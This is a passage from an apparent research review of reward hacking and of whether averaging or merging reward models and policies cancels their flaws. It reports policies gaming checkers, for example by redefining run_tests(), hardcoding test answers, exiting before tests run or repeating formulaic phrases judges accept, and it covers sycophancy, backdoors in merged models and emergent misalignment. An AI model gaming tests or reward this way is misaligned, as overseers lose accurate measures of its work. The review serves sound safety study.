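Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reliably signal that a text is unlike anything in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the evidence for two labels is balanced, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy away from the boundary and into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

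To see how this can happen, suppose that five reward models each learn a linear bonus for summary length, with slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. True quality follows x − x²/4, where x is the extra length, so it rises until x = 2 and then falls. Nearly all the training data lies between 0 and 2, where longer summaries really are better.

| Extra length | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | True quality |
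|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.8, 5.4, 6.0, 6.6, 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | −3.0 |

All five models rank the training examples correctly, so held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. At an extra length of 6, their scores differ by up to 2.4 points, six times as much as at a length of 1. But the mean has also grown sixfold, and even the lowest score ranks the padded summary first of the three. The slope of each line varies with the seed but is always positive, which is enough for a policy to learn the exploit.

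Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer their convergence theorem, described earlier, to explain the surviving exploits. If the average reward model overrates length, a larger ensemble will only favor padded answers more reliably. They also show that the loss of gold reward depends on the exponential of the reward error divided by the KL penalty, so a modest shared error can cause a large loss when the penalty is weak.

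The extrapolation account fits length and copying better than it fits lists. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the human comparisons contained no obvious trend for the models to extend. The models may have learned to associate lists with good answers in pretraining. All five pretraining runs drew their text from the same web corpus, so they could easily have learned the same association. Alternatively, lists may have been a proxy for another quality that annotators preferred, such as thoroughness.

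### Varying the base model

A new pretraining seed is a fairly small change because the architecture, corpus and preference data stay the same. The gain from 87.3 to 90.0 percent may therefore underestimate what greater variety could do. The obvious next step is to build the reward models on different base models.

There is good evidence that the choice of base model changes some of a reward model's errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships.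 On average, the ten top-scoring answers for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For Llama-based models, they included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original pretrained models gave to these words. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings, and found that the difference was surprisingly durable. If a developer builds every reward model on Llama, the models will therefore all share this bias, whichever fine-tuning seeds are used. Adding Gemma-based models would dilute it, but the result would be a compromise between two inherited biases, which need not match what the annotators wanted.

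Other biases point the same way in every model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark, and three of those came from one developer's training pipeline but had different base models. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft.

A test of length bias used school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either about 170 or about 480 words long. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often at either length. The older model chose it more often when it was long. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was long, because their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers and the models had overcorrected. Averaging models with opposite biases should cancel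 part of the error.

Averaging would do much less to remove the penalty on expressing doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Since every model errs in the same direction, their average must too, and policies trained on any of them would be rewarded for sounding more certain than they should.

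Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was also common to all five. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right when it scored the answers without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer at these rates:

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
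| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen AI, on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | 63% |

The base model and the developer both affected the size of this bias, but all of the models had it. Fein and colleagues did not test an ensemble of the five. Averaging them could produce less bias than the worst model has, but some sycophancy would very probably remain.

They also tried correcting each reward model directly. They found the direction in a model's internal activations that separated, for example, long correct answers from short ones, and removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. In a test with 64 candidate replies per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging. It failed on sycophancy, which averaging is also unlikely to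 cancel. Removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### Shared errors across model families

Reward models start out as language models, so errors that language models share may limit any ensemble of reward models. Three studies have measured such errors. None involved reinforcement learning, and their relevance to reward hacking is indirect.

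In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on the other, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

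Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement only modestly. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6, but pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy had a stronger effect than a shared developer. According to the regression, two models from different companies would agree on 74 percent of their joint errors if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer would add only about 2 points.

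Part of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same answer, which could exaggerate the trend.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

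κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each put 80 percent of their probability on the correct option out of four, they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 75 percent gives a κ of 0.28. Across 130 models, each compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, κ rose with capability. Harder questions raised κ only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

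Goel and colleagues also had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a policy could increase its reward by adopting the judge's mistakes.

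How much an extra judge is worth depends on this correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey sampling. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their combined vote carries as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they classified how pairs of sentences relate, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On a test of preferences between pairs of responses, which is closer to what a reward model does, the nine were worth 1.99.

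Judges' errors were correlated almost as strongly across families (0.389) as within them (about 0.436). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation would make the nine judges worth 3.5 votes, but how to do that is an open question.

### Training against a panel of judges

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested whether judges from different families could stop reward hacking during training. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without access to the answers. After each solution, a judge received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the judge was the current policy itself. The training objective had no KL penalty.

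At first, this raised accuracy from about 30 percent to more than 90, close to that of a policy trained with the true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then added three frozen judges, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged the four log-probabilities. This average penalizes disagreement more than an ordinary vote does. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth assigns it 1 percent, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned 31 percent. A single judge that gave the formula a low probability of "Yes" could therefore have greatly reduced its reward.

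The panel made the reward smoother, but accuracy showed the same late collapse. The policy again found templates that most of the judges scored as correct even when the solutions were wrong. Although different developers had trained the judges on different data, the judges shared a weakness that the policy found, much as the correlations between families would suggest.

The test put the panel at a disadvantage in some ways. One of the panel's four members was the policy under training, and another, SmolLM, had led to declining accuracy when it was the only judge. All four were small by current standards. Stronger judges might not have rewarded these particular phrases, although the studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues suggest that the errors such judges still made would be more alike.

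Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge and kept accuracy stable throughout the extended training, which extra judges had not done, by showing it the true answers to 10 percent of the training problems. With 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly. The policy could not distinguish these problems from the rest, so a template that fooled the judge elsewhere would sometimes fail because the judge had the true answer. The logarithm may also have helped, because a confident "No" lowers the reward far more than a confident "Yes" can raise it.

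## Merging models with known flaws

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew beforehand which model would have which flaw. Other researchers have given models known flaws, averaged their parameters and measured how much of each flaw remained. This directly tests whether averaging cancels flaws, but the flaws came from supervised training rather than reward, so the results apply to reward hacking only by analogy.

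### Shortcuts, social bias and memorised text

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) hypothesized that averaging models' parameters preserves knowledge the models share and tends to erase knowledge that only one of them has. "Knowledge" here includes bad habits. They expected a merged model's score on any test to fall between the lowest and highest scores of its members. If the members all score about the same, the merged model should too. If only one member scores highly, the merged model's score could fall almost anywhere in that range, so only an experiment can show how much of that member's knowledge is lost.

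The researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In part of each copy's training data, made-up tokens gave away the answer, for instance by their order. Each copy learned a different shortcut and applied it correctly more than 95 percent of the time. When they averaged two copies, the merged model still classified ordinary reviews well but had lost most of both shortcuts. With six copies and six shortcuts, accuracy on the shortcut examples fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews improved slightly. A single model trained on all the data together kept most of the shortcuts.

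The researchers then trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging the models erased the separate shortcuts but preserved the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy. This matches what the task-vector split predicts for run-specific and shared exploits.

Averaging removed real biases less completely than it removed shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues trained one tweet classifier on data that linked the label to the author's gender and another on data that linked it to the author's age. Averaging the two classifiers reduced the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063, and between men and women from 0.122 to 0.047. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

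These two results come from different merges, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best for each bias. In the merge for age bias, the age-biased model had a weight of 0.3. If the other model had no age bias, dilution would leave 30 percent of the original gap, or about 0.056, which is close to the measured 0.063. The gender gap shrank to 0.047, below the 0.073 expected from dilution.

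The experiments on memorised text show most clearly how the number of models matters. The researchers fine-tuned up to four copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 3,000 news articles each. Of these, 1,000 were the same for every copy and 2,000 were unique to each. The table compares how well the merged model and the original GPT-2 predicted the articles. A score of 1 means the merged model did no better than the original, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

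| Models merged | Articles that one model had seen | Articles that all had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Each model added to the average weakened the memory of articles that only one model had seen, though by less each time. Much of that memory remained even with four models. Their average scored 0.76 on these articles, whereas complete forgetting would score about 1.28, because the average did worse than the original GPT-2 on held-out text. The articles that every model had seen stayed almost fully memorised.

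### Splitting the data so that biases differ

If averaging removes only what the models don't share, a developer could try to make their biases differ. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) did this by randomly splitting 326,000 examples of instructions and responses into four portions, fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2-7B on each, and averaging the four copies. The merged model scored higher than a single model trained on all the data at once on each of nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. On GSM8K, for example, the merged model scored 20.6 percent and the single model scored 18.5 percent.

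It also beat a uniform soup of models that were each trained on the full data with different settings. The soup scored 19.0 percent on GSM8K and was also behind on the other eight benchmarks. Fu and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same examples acquire overlapping biases, which averaging can't remove. The same problem may arise in reinforcement learning, where separate runs usually share both prompts and reward.

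But another possible reason the split helped is that each copy trained on only a quarter of the data, so it had less opportunity to overfit. The soup also did better on one of two instruction-following tests, scoring 7.48 to the split-data model's 6.60.

The researchers had no direct measure of bias, so they compared the four copies' mistakes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of the questions that at least one copy got wrong, all four got 48.7 percent wrong. Each copy was the only one to miss just 3.3 to 4.8 percent. The merged model correctly answered most of the questions that only one copy missed, as the cancellation claim predicts, but these made up just 17 percent of the missed questions. Many of the shared mistakes probably reflect missing knowledge instead of bias, since a small model can't answer some of the questions.

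A random split also can't isolate a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers. Grouping similar examples together before training gave no clear advantage over splitting at random.

### How many models it takes to weaken a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored classifier may classify ordinary reviews correctly but label any review containing the trigger as negative. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the answer the attacker wanted.

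In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged each of five BERT classifiers, which had different backdoors, with one clean model. They then averaged all five together without a clean model. The table lists each backdoor by its name in earlier research and gives its success rate in percent.

| Backdoor | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | All five merged | Clean model alone |
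|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 41.4 |

The last column shows how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer by mistake, which is roughly the lowest rate that merging can reach. Merging five flawed models worked better than merging one flawed model with one clean one, because each backdoor had a fifth of the weight instead of half. All five backdoors produced the same answer, "negative", so their triggers had to differ for the merge to work.

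Adding more clean models also helped. In another experiment, the clean classifiers had trained on other collections of reviews. With one of them in the merge, the BadNet backdoor still succeeded 78 to 99.5 percent of the time, depending on which one. With two, the rate was 22 to 54 percent, and with three it was 13 percent.

The drop is probably so steep because a classifier outputs only its top-scoring answer. A backdoor can lose half its strength and still determine the answer, until the other evidence outweighs it. A language model that samples its responses should show a smoother decline, and it might still use a weakened exploit occasionally.

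A flaw is harder to remove by averaging when training has reinforced it for longer. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three, the backdoor still succeeded 67.3 percent of the time, clearly the worst result among nine combinations of training lengths. Merging all five backdoored models with a clean one largely solved the problem, even when their training lengths varied at random.

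The merging method made little difference when all the models had trained on the same reviews. The average success rate was 23.1 percent with plain averaging and 22.8 percent with TIES. This is some evidence against the earlier worry that TIES would preserve a change found in only one model. But TIES did worse than plain averaging when the clean models came from other datasets.

### When plain averaging fails

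Plain averaging was much less effective when each model had learned a different task. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, two of which were backdoored. All six started from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text.

| Measure, in percent | Separate models | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
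| Backdoor success on the two affected tasks | 99.2 | 93.1 |
| Accuracy on those two tasks | 91.9 | 79.0 |
| Backdoor success on reading house numbers, whose model was clean | 36.2 | 73.2 |

Averaging lowered accuracy on the affected tasks by 13 points but lowered the backdoors' success rate by only 6. It also spread the backdoors to a task whose own model was clean. When four of the six models were backdoored, the average success rate on the affected tasks was lower, at 75.5 percent, mainly because the backdoors on the two additional tasks were easier to weaken. The success rate on house numbers rose to 89.1 percent.

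In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, every model had learned to classify reviews, so the others could counteract the backdoored one. But in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, only one model had learned each task. When they also added a clean model for each affected task, the average success rate across all six tasks fell from 53.8 to 29.5 percent with two backdoored models and from 68.9 to 33.6 percent with four. The separate clean models averaged 24.8 percent.

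Reinforcement learning runs that use the same prompts are closer to the experiments on reviews. But if a developer merges a coding policy with a mathematics policy, the coding policy may be the only one that learned to cheat on programming tests, and the mathematics policy may not have learned a better way to solve those problems.

Averaging can fail to remove a flaw, even when every model has learned the same task, if the flaw relies on a weakness in their common pretrained model. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones in equal proportions. When the trigger was an arbitrary pattern, the backdoor succeeded about 0.2 percent of the time on one dataset and 0.3 percent on another. When the trigger exploited a weakness in the pretrained model, the rates were 27 and 84 percent.

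Triggers of this kind worked even when all the merged models were clean. Each model's parameters can be written as the starting parameters θ₀ plus a task vector, which is the change made by later training. The weakness is in θ₀, and averaging changes only the task vectors. A flaw already in the reference policy would likewise survive averaging unless training had weakened it.

### Removing flaws, or spreading them out

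Averaging might also help without removing any flaw. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue that an averaged model can rely on more spurious features than its members do and still make fewer mistakes, because it relies less on each one. A feature is spurious if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

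In their example, two models learn to recognise dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. In training, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. The models then see a dog with brown fur standing on grass:

| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
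| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right. It still uses the background and the fur, which now point to different wrong answers.

The same thing happened with real classifiers. The researchers averaged the parameters of a pretrained CLIP model and a fine-tuned version of it, and the merged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong. On images unlike those used for fine-tuning, the pretrained model averaged 58.1 percent accuracy, the fine-tuned model 53.8 and the merged model 63.0.

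To see why spreading helps, suppose a model uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, all with equal weight. The spurious features can outvote the reliable ones only if all three point to the same wrong animal. If each has a 30 percent chance of pointing to each of the two wrong animals, this happens 5.4 percent of the time. Combining two such models that have no features in common gives four reliable features and six spurious ones. For the spurious features to win, at least five of the six must point to the same wrong animal and none to the right one, which happens about 1 percent of the time. Both figures exclude ties. The combined model fails about a fifth as often, even though it has twice as many spurious features.

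Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit in training. Two networks learned to rely on different patches. When they made the colours less reliable, the networks scored about 71 and 72 percent, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 78.6 percent. When the images had only one colour feature, both networks learned it and averaging barely helped. So on this theory too, averaging doesn't fix a flaw that the models share.

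The theories differ over what happens to flaws the models don't share. The shortcuts in *Fuse to Forget* seemed to disappear, but weak traces may have remained without changing the classifier's top answer. The memorisation test used a continuous scale and did find traces, which suggests that averaging weakens such flaws without removing them completely.

Lin and colleagues' theory is also consistent with WARM's p² rule. If only one of two models has learned a feature, averaging their outputs halves that feature's strength relative to a feature both have learned, and averaging their parameters cuts it to a quarter.

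Coste and colleagues' experiments with averaged rewards showed that traces of a flaw matter more if optimization continues. Ordinary changes in the data rarely make five out of six spurious features agree, but a policy in training may find the rare responses on which they do.

The benefit of averaging also shrinks when one model is much more confident than the others, because its mistakes dominate. The fine-tuned CLIP model was overconfident on unfamiliar images, and training it to be less confident raised the merged model's accuracy from 63.0 to 64.9 percent. Overconfidence might also explain why the backdoor with the longest training survived so well in Arora and colleagues' experiment. A policy that has used an exploit for thousands of training steps could have a similarly large influence on an average.

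### From planted flaws to learned exploits

Planted flaws are independent because the researchers choose which model gets which flaw. But a policy learns an exploit because it earns reward, and an exploit that earns reward in one run will usually do so in the others. Fu and Xue similarly say that merging experts inside a reward model may reduce variance if the experts' errors are diverse enough and suited to parameter averaging, but they don't guarantee this.

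Adding models to an average helps more when a flaw is confined to one model than when it recurs across training runs. If exactly one of M models has a flaw, that model's share of the average is 1/M, which approaches zero as M grows. If every run has a probability q of learning an exploit, the share of models with that exploit approaches q. With q at 0.7, about seven policies in ten will have it, and about seventy in a hundred. Adding more runs makes this share more predictable but doesn't reduce it.

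Emergent misalignment falls between planted flaws and reward hacking. When developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, it also begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects, a side effect that the examples don't directly teach. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) compares how well such side effects and the trained behaviour survive merging. Methods designed to reduce interference between models weakened both the most, and weakened the side effects somewhat more than the trained behaviour. Merging can therefore weaken a flaw that nobody planted, but it may weaken what the model was meant to learn almost as much.

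Separately trained models may also develop such a side effect in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces the misbehaviour to attention heads, which a language model uses to relate tokens to one another. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. Restoring each model's five selected heads to their original contributions reduced the misbehaviour more than replacing random heads did. The overlap suggests that learned flaws are less independent than planted ones, although heads in the same location could have changed in different ways.

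Arora and colleagues merged one backdoored model with one clean one, which is the closest comparison to an exploit that only some runs learn. In the merged models, the backdoors succeeded 35 to 66 percent of the time when both models had trained on the same reviews, and up to 99.5 percent of the time when the clean model had trained on different reviews.

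## Whether separate runs learn the same exploit

How much averaging helps depends on how many runs learn to hack and whether they learn the same hack. Few researchers have set out to measure this, but several have trained repeatedly against one flawed reward and reported the result of each run.

### Sixty-four problems and a faulty checker

The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues is the most detailed, because the task is small enough to compute every probability exactly. Each of the 64 prompts is a multiplication problem with two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses are the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it gave the right answer 44 percent of the time, doing well on some problems and almost never solving others.

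The checker accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. To measure hacking, the researchers divide the probability of the accepted wrong answer by the probability of all accepted answers, then average over the problems:

hack fraction = (1/64) · Σₓ P(accepted wrong answer | x) / P(any accepted answer | x)

If the policy answers a problem correctly 40 percent of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 10 percent of the time, that problem contributes 0.2. The other 50 percent of responses earn nothing and don't count.

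The experiment varies universality, the paper's term for the share of prompts on which the checker accepts a given wrong answer. If the checker accepts "07" on all 64 problems, the universality of "07" is 1. If it accepts a different wrong answer on each problem, each of those answers has a universality of 1/64. The checker makes 64 errors in both cases, so the error count can't distinguish them.

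An exploit is universal if it works on every prompt, even if only one run out of ten learns it. All ten runs could also learn an exploit that works on just a single prompt.

Before training, the hack fraction was about 0.128. When universality was 1/64, it fell to 0.025 on average over ten runs, and accuracy ended at 97 percent. When universality was 1, the hack fraction rose to 0.160, and accuracy ended at 84 percent.

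### How problems affect one another

In this kind of reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the policy's average reward on that problem, and less likely if it is below. If the policy passes the checker on a fraction V of its attempts, a wrong answer that the checker accepts is 1 − V above the average, and one that it rejects is V below. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, each update also affects the answer's probability on the other problems.

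Now suppose the wrong answer is equally likely on every problem and that adjustments carry over equally between problems. If the checker accepts the answer on a share u of the problems, the total push is proportional to

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

The wrong answer therefore becomes more likely when it works on a larger share of problems than the policy currently passes. The pass rate began near 0.48 and rose during training. A wrong answer that worked on three-quarters of the problems would become more likely at first, then less likely once the pass rate exceeded that share. If it worked on every problem, no problem would make it less likely.

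To check this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, so that training on one problem couldn't affect another. Universality then made almost no difference, and the universal wrong answer's share fell by 9 percentage points. The formula is still only a rough guide, because other effects of sharing parameters were about as large. A version that used the measured probabilities predicted the direction of the push correctly for 93 percent of averages over problems but only 70 percent of individual problems.

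The checker is the same in every run, and the pass rate rises in every successful run, so none of the quantities in the formula depends on chance during training. This mechanism should therefore push separate runs in the same direction, toward either more hacking or less.

### Ten seeds at different learning rates

Nevertheless, at the learning rate the researchers selected, the ten runs with a universal wrong answer ended with hack fractions ranging from 0.02 to 0.56, as described earlier. Five runs finished at 0.08 or below, and four between 0.14 and 0.22. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting level, and the run at 0.56 accounted for more than a third of the sum of the ten hack fractions.

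At higher learning rates, the runs still differed in how much they hacked, but all of them hacked more than before training. The table also gives results for GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. The main experiment computed each update from the exact probabilities instead of from samples.

| Learning rate | Exact updates: runs that hacked more than before | Average change in hack fraction | GRPO: runs that hacked more than before | Average change in hack fraction |
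|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2 of 10 | −0.05 | 3 of 10 | −0.03 |
| 0.001 (selected) | 5 of 10 | +0.03 | 10 of 10 | +0.62 |
| 0.003 | 10 of 10 | +0.60 | 10 of 10 | +0.87 |

With exact updates, the checker's reward was essentially perfect at both 0.001 and 0.003. A developer who saw only the reward couldn't have known that training had increased hacking in half the runs at one setting and in all of them at the other.

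Li and colleagues did not average any policies, so the effect of averaging has to be inferred from their results. Their ten policies would also be poorly suited to averaging, because the seed set both the initial parameters and the wrong answer that the checker accepted. If ten runs with the same spread of hack fractions had instead started from one model, with a checker that accepted the same wrong answer in every run, a mixture of the policies at the selected learning rate would have a hack fraction of about 0.16, the mean of its members. Their geometric average would have a hack fraction of about 0.12 if each run hacked at the same rate on every problem.

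But the hacking was probably uneven. The wrong answer was more likely than the right one on 16 percent of problems, about the same as the average hack fraction, which suggests that a typical run hacked a few problems nearly every time and the rest hardly ever. The geometric average would then act much like a vote on each problem. It would favor the right answer almost everywhere if the runs had hacked different problems, but would change little if they had hacked the same ones.

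The runs may well have gone wrong on the same problems, because the researchers made the same problems hard for the starting model under every seed. On the three hardest problems, the model's initial training data made the accepted wrong answer more likely than the right one. The paper doesn't compare the runs problem by problem, so this is a guess.

At the higher learning rate, averaging has less chance of removing the exploit. The average hack fraction was about 0.73, so a mixture would give the wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of its accepted responses. No run ended with a hack fraction below its starting level, so there is no clean run to lower the average.

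Repairing the checker worked better when the repair targeted the one wrong answer that worked on all 64 problems than when it targeted the 64 wrong answers that worked on one problem each. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, and the models had learned both kinds of wrong answer beforehand. Fixing the error shared by all the problems left accuracy 38 percentage points higher than the other repair did at the higher learning rate, and 8 points higher at the lower one.

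### One loophole that works on every problem

A coding benchmark from 2025 contains a realistic exploit of this universal kind. Each prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one, and the solution only has to pass whatever tests the model wrote.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09 percent of its responses. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasures, the model learned to hack, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Across three seeds, the trained models hacked in an average of 79 percent of test responses.

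The runs all used the same loophole, although the code varied. Some responses defined an empty test function, while others checked only a few cases with hardcoded answers or printed results without checking them. These differences probably would not do much to help averaging cancel the exploit. If the policies all write a new run_tests() and differ only in its contents, a token-by-token average will still write one, and almost any version earns the reward.

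Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in the repeated runs described earlier. They labelled every response as correct, hacking or other, so their data show when each run began to hack but not which version of the hack it used most. On average, hacking took over 97 percent later with four prompt orders that they chose using a simulator of training than with four that were more ordinary.

Because runs start hacking at different times, an average of runs stopped at the same step may combine policies that already hack with others that don't yet. The average will hack less than its worst members, but longer training would probably remove that advantage.

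Countermeasures can also leave some runs hacking and others not. In one test on the 2025 benchmark, a language model flagged suspected hacks, and training excluded the flagged responses. Two of the three runs learned to hack anyway. Across the countermeasures that relied on a monitor, most runs either avoided the hack or ended up using it in 40 to 60 percent of responses. Averaging could weaken the exploit in such a group, but a developer who can measure the hacking would do better to discard the runs that learned it.

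### Several loopholes at once

The research group EleutherAI reports nearly the opposite in *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker tests whether a solution works. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the faulty and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from buggy solutions that weren't attempts to hack but still passed a faulty checker.

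A smaller model from the same family hacked every time on the 2025 benchmark, which seems odd. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models tend not to carry hacking habits from one problem to another. A fine-tuning experiment supports this. After training on examples of 13 exploit types, Qwen 3 32B exploited 13 unfamiliar types less than 5 percent of the time without prompting, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did so about 25 percent of the time.

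Another possible explanation is how many problems each exploit works on. Overwriting run_tests() works on every problem in the 2025 benchmark, but if the 26 exploit types are evenly spread, each works on only about 4 percent of EleutherAI's problems. In the multiplication experiment, problems where a trick failed reduced its use. Nobody has tested whether this happened here.

EleutherAI tried many variations of the training but doesn't report how many runs or seeds it used. We therefore can't tell how many runs hacked, or whether the occasional hacks were the same across runs.

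Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute do report repeated runs in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their coding tasks had three loopholes that let a program make every comparison come out equal, exit before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. They fine-tuned four models on documents describing these hacks, then ran reinforcement learning twice on each. The two Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and the two GPT-OSS models did so in neither.

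For every model, the two seeds agreed on whether hacking appeared. But the researchers report only each run's overall hacking rate, not its rate for each loophole, so two runs with similar rates might have learned different hacks. The runs differed in their side effects. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, the two Olmo 7B runs misbehaved 65 and 39 percent of the time. Averaging might therefore change these side effects differently from the hack itself.

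### Which exploit comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tracked which exploit each run learned. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used a language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept absurd responses. One such judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63 percent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 percent.

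The researchers followed 14 patterns of this kind. Before training, they estimated how many rewards each pattern would earn per step:

exposure = 256 · p · a

Here 256 is the number of responses per step, p is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and a is how often the judge accepts it. A pattern with p at 2 percent and a at 60 percent would be rewarded about three times per step. The original model almost never produced any of the patterns, so the researchers added them in a short fine-tuning stage, varying the amount of each pattern across three seeds.

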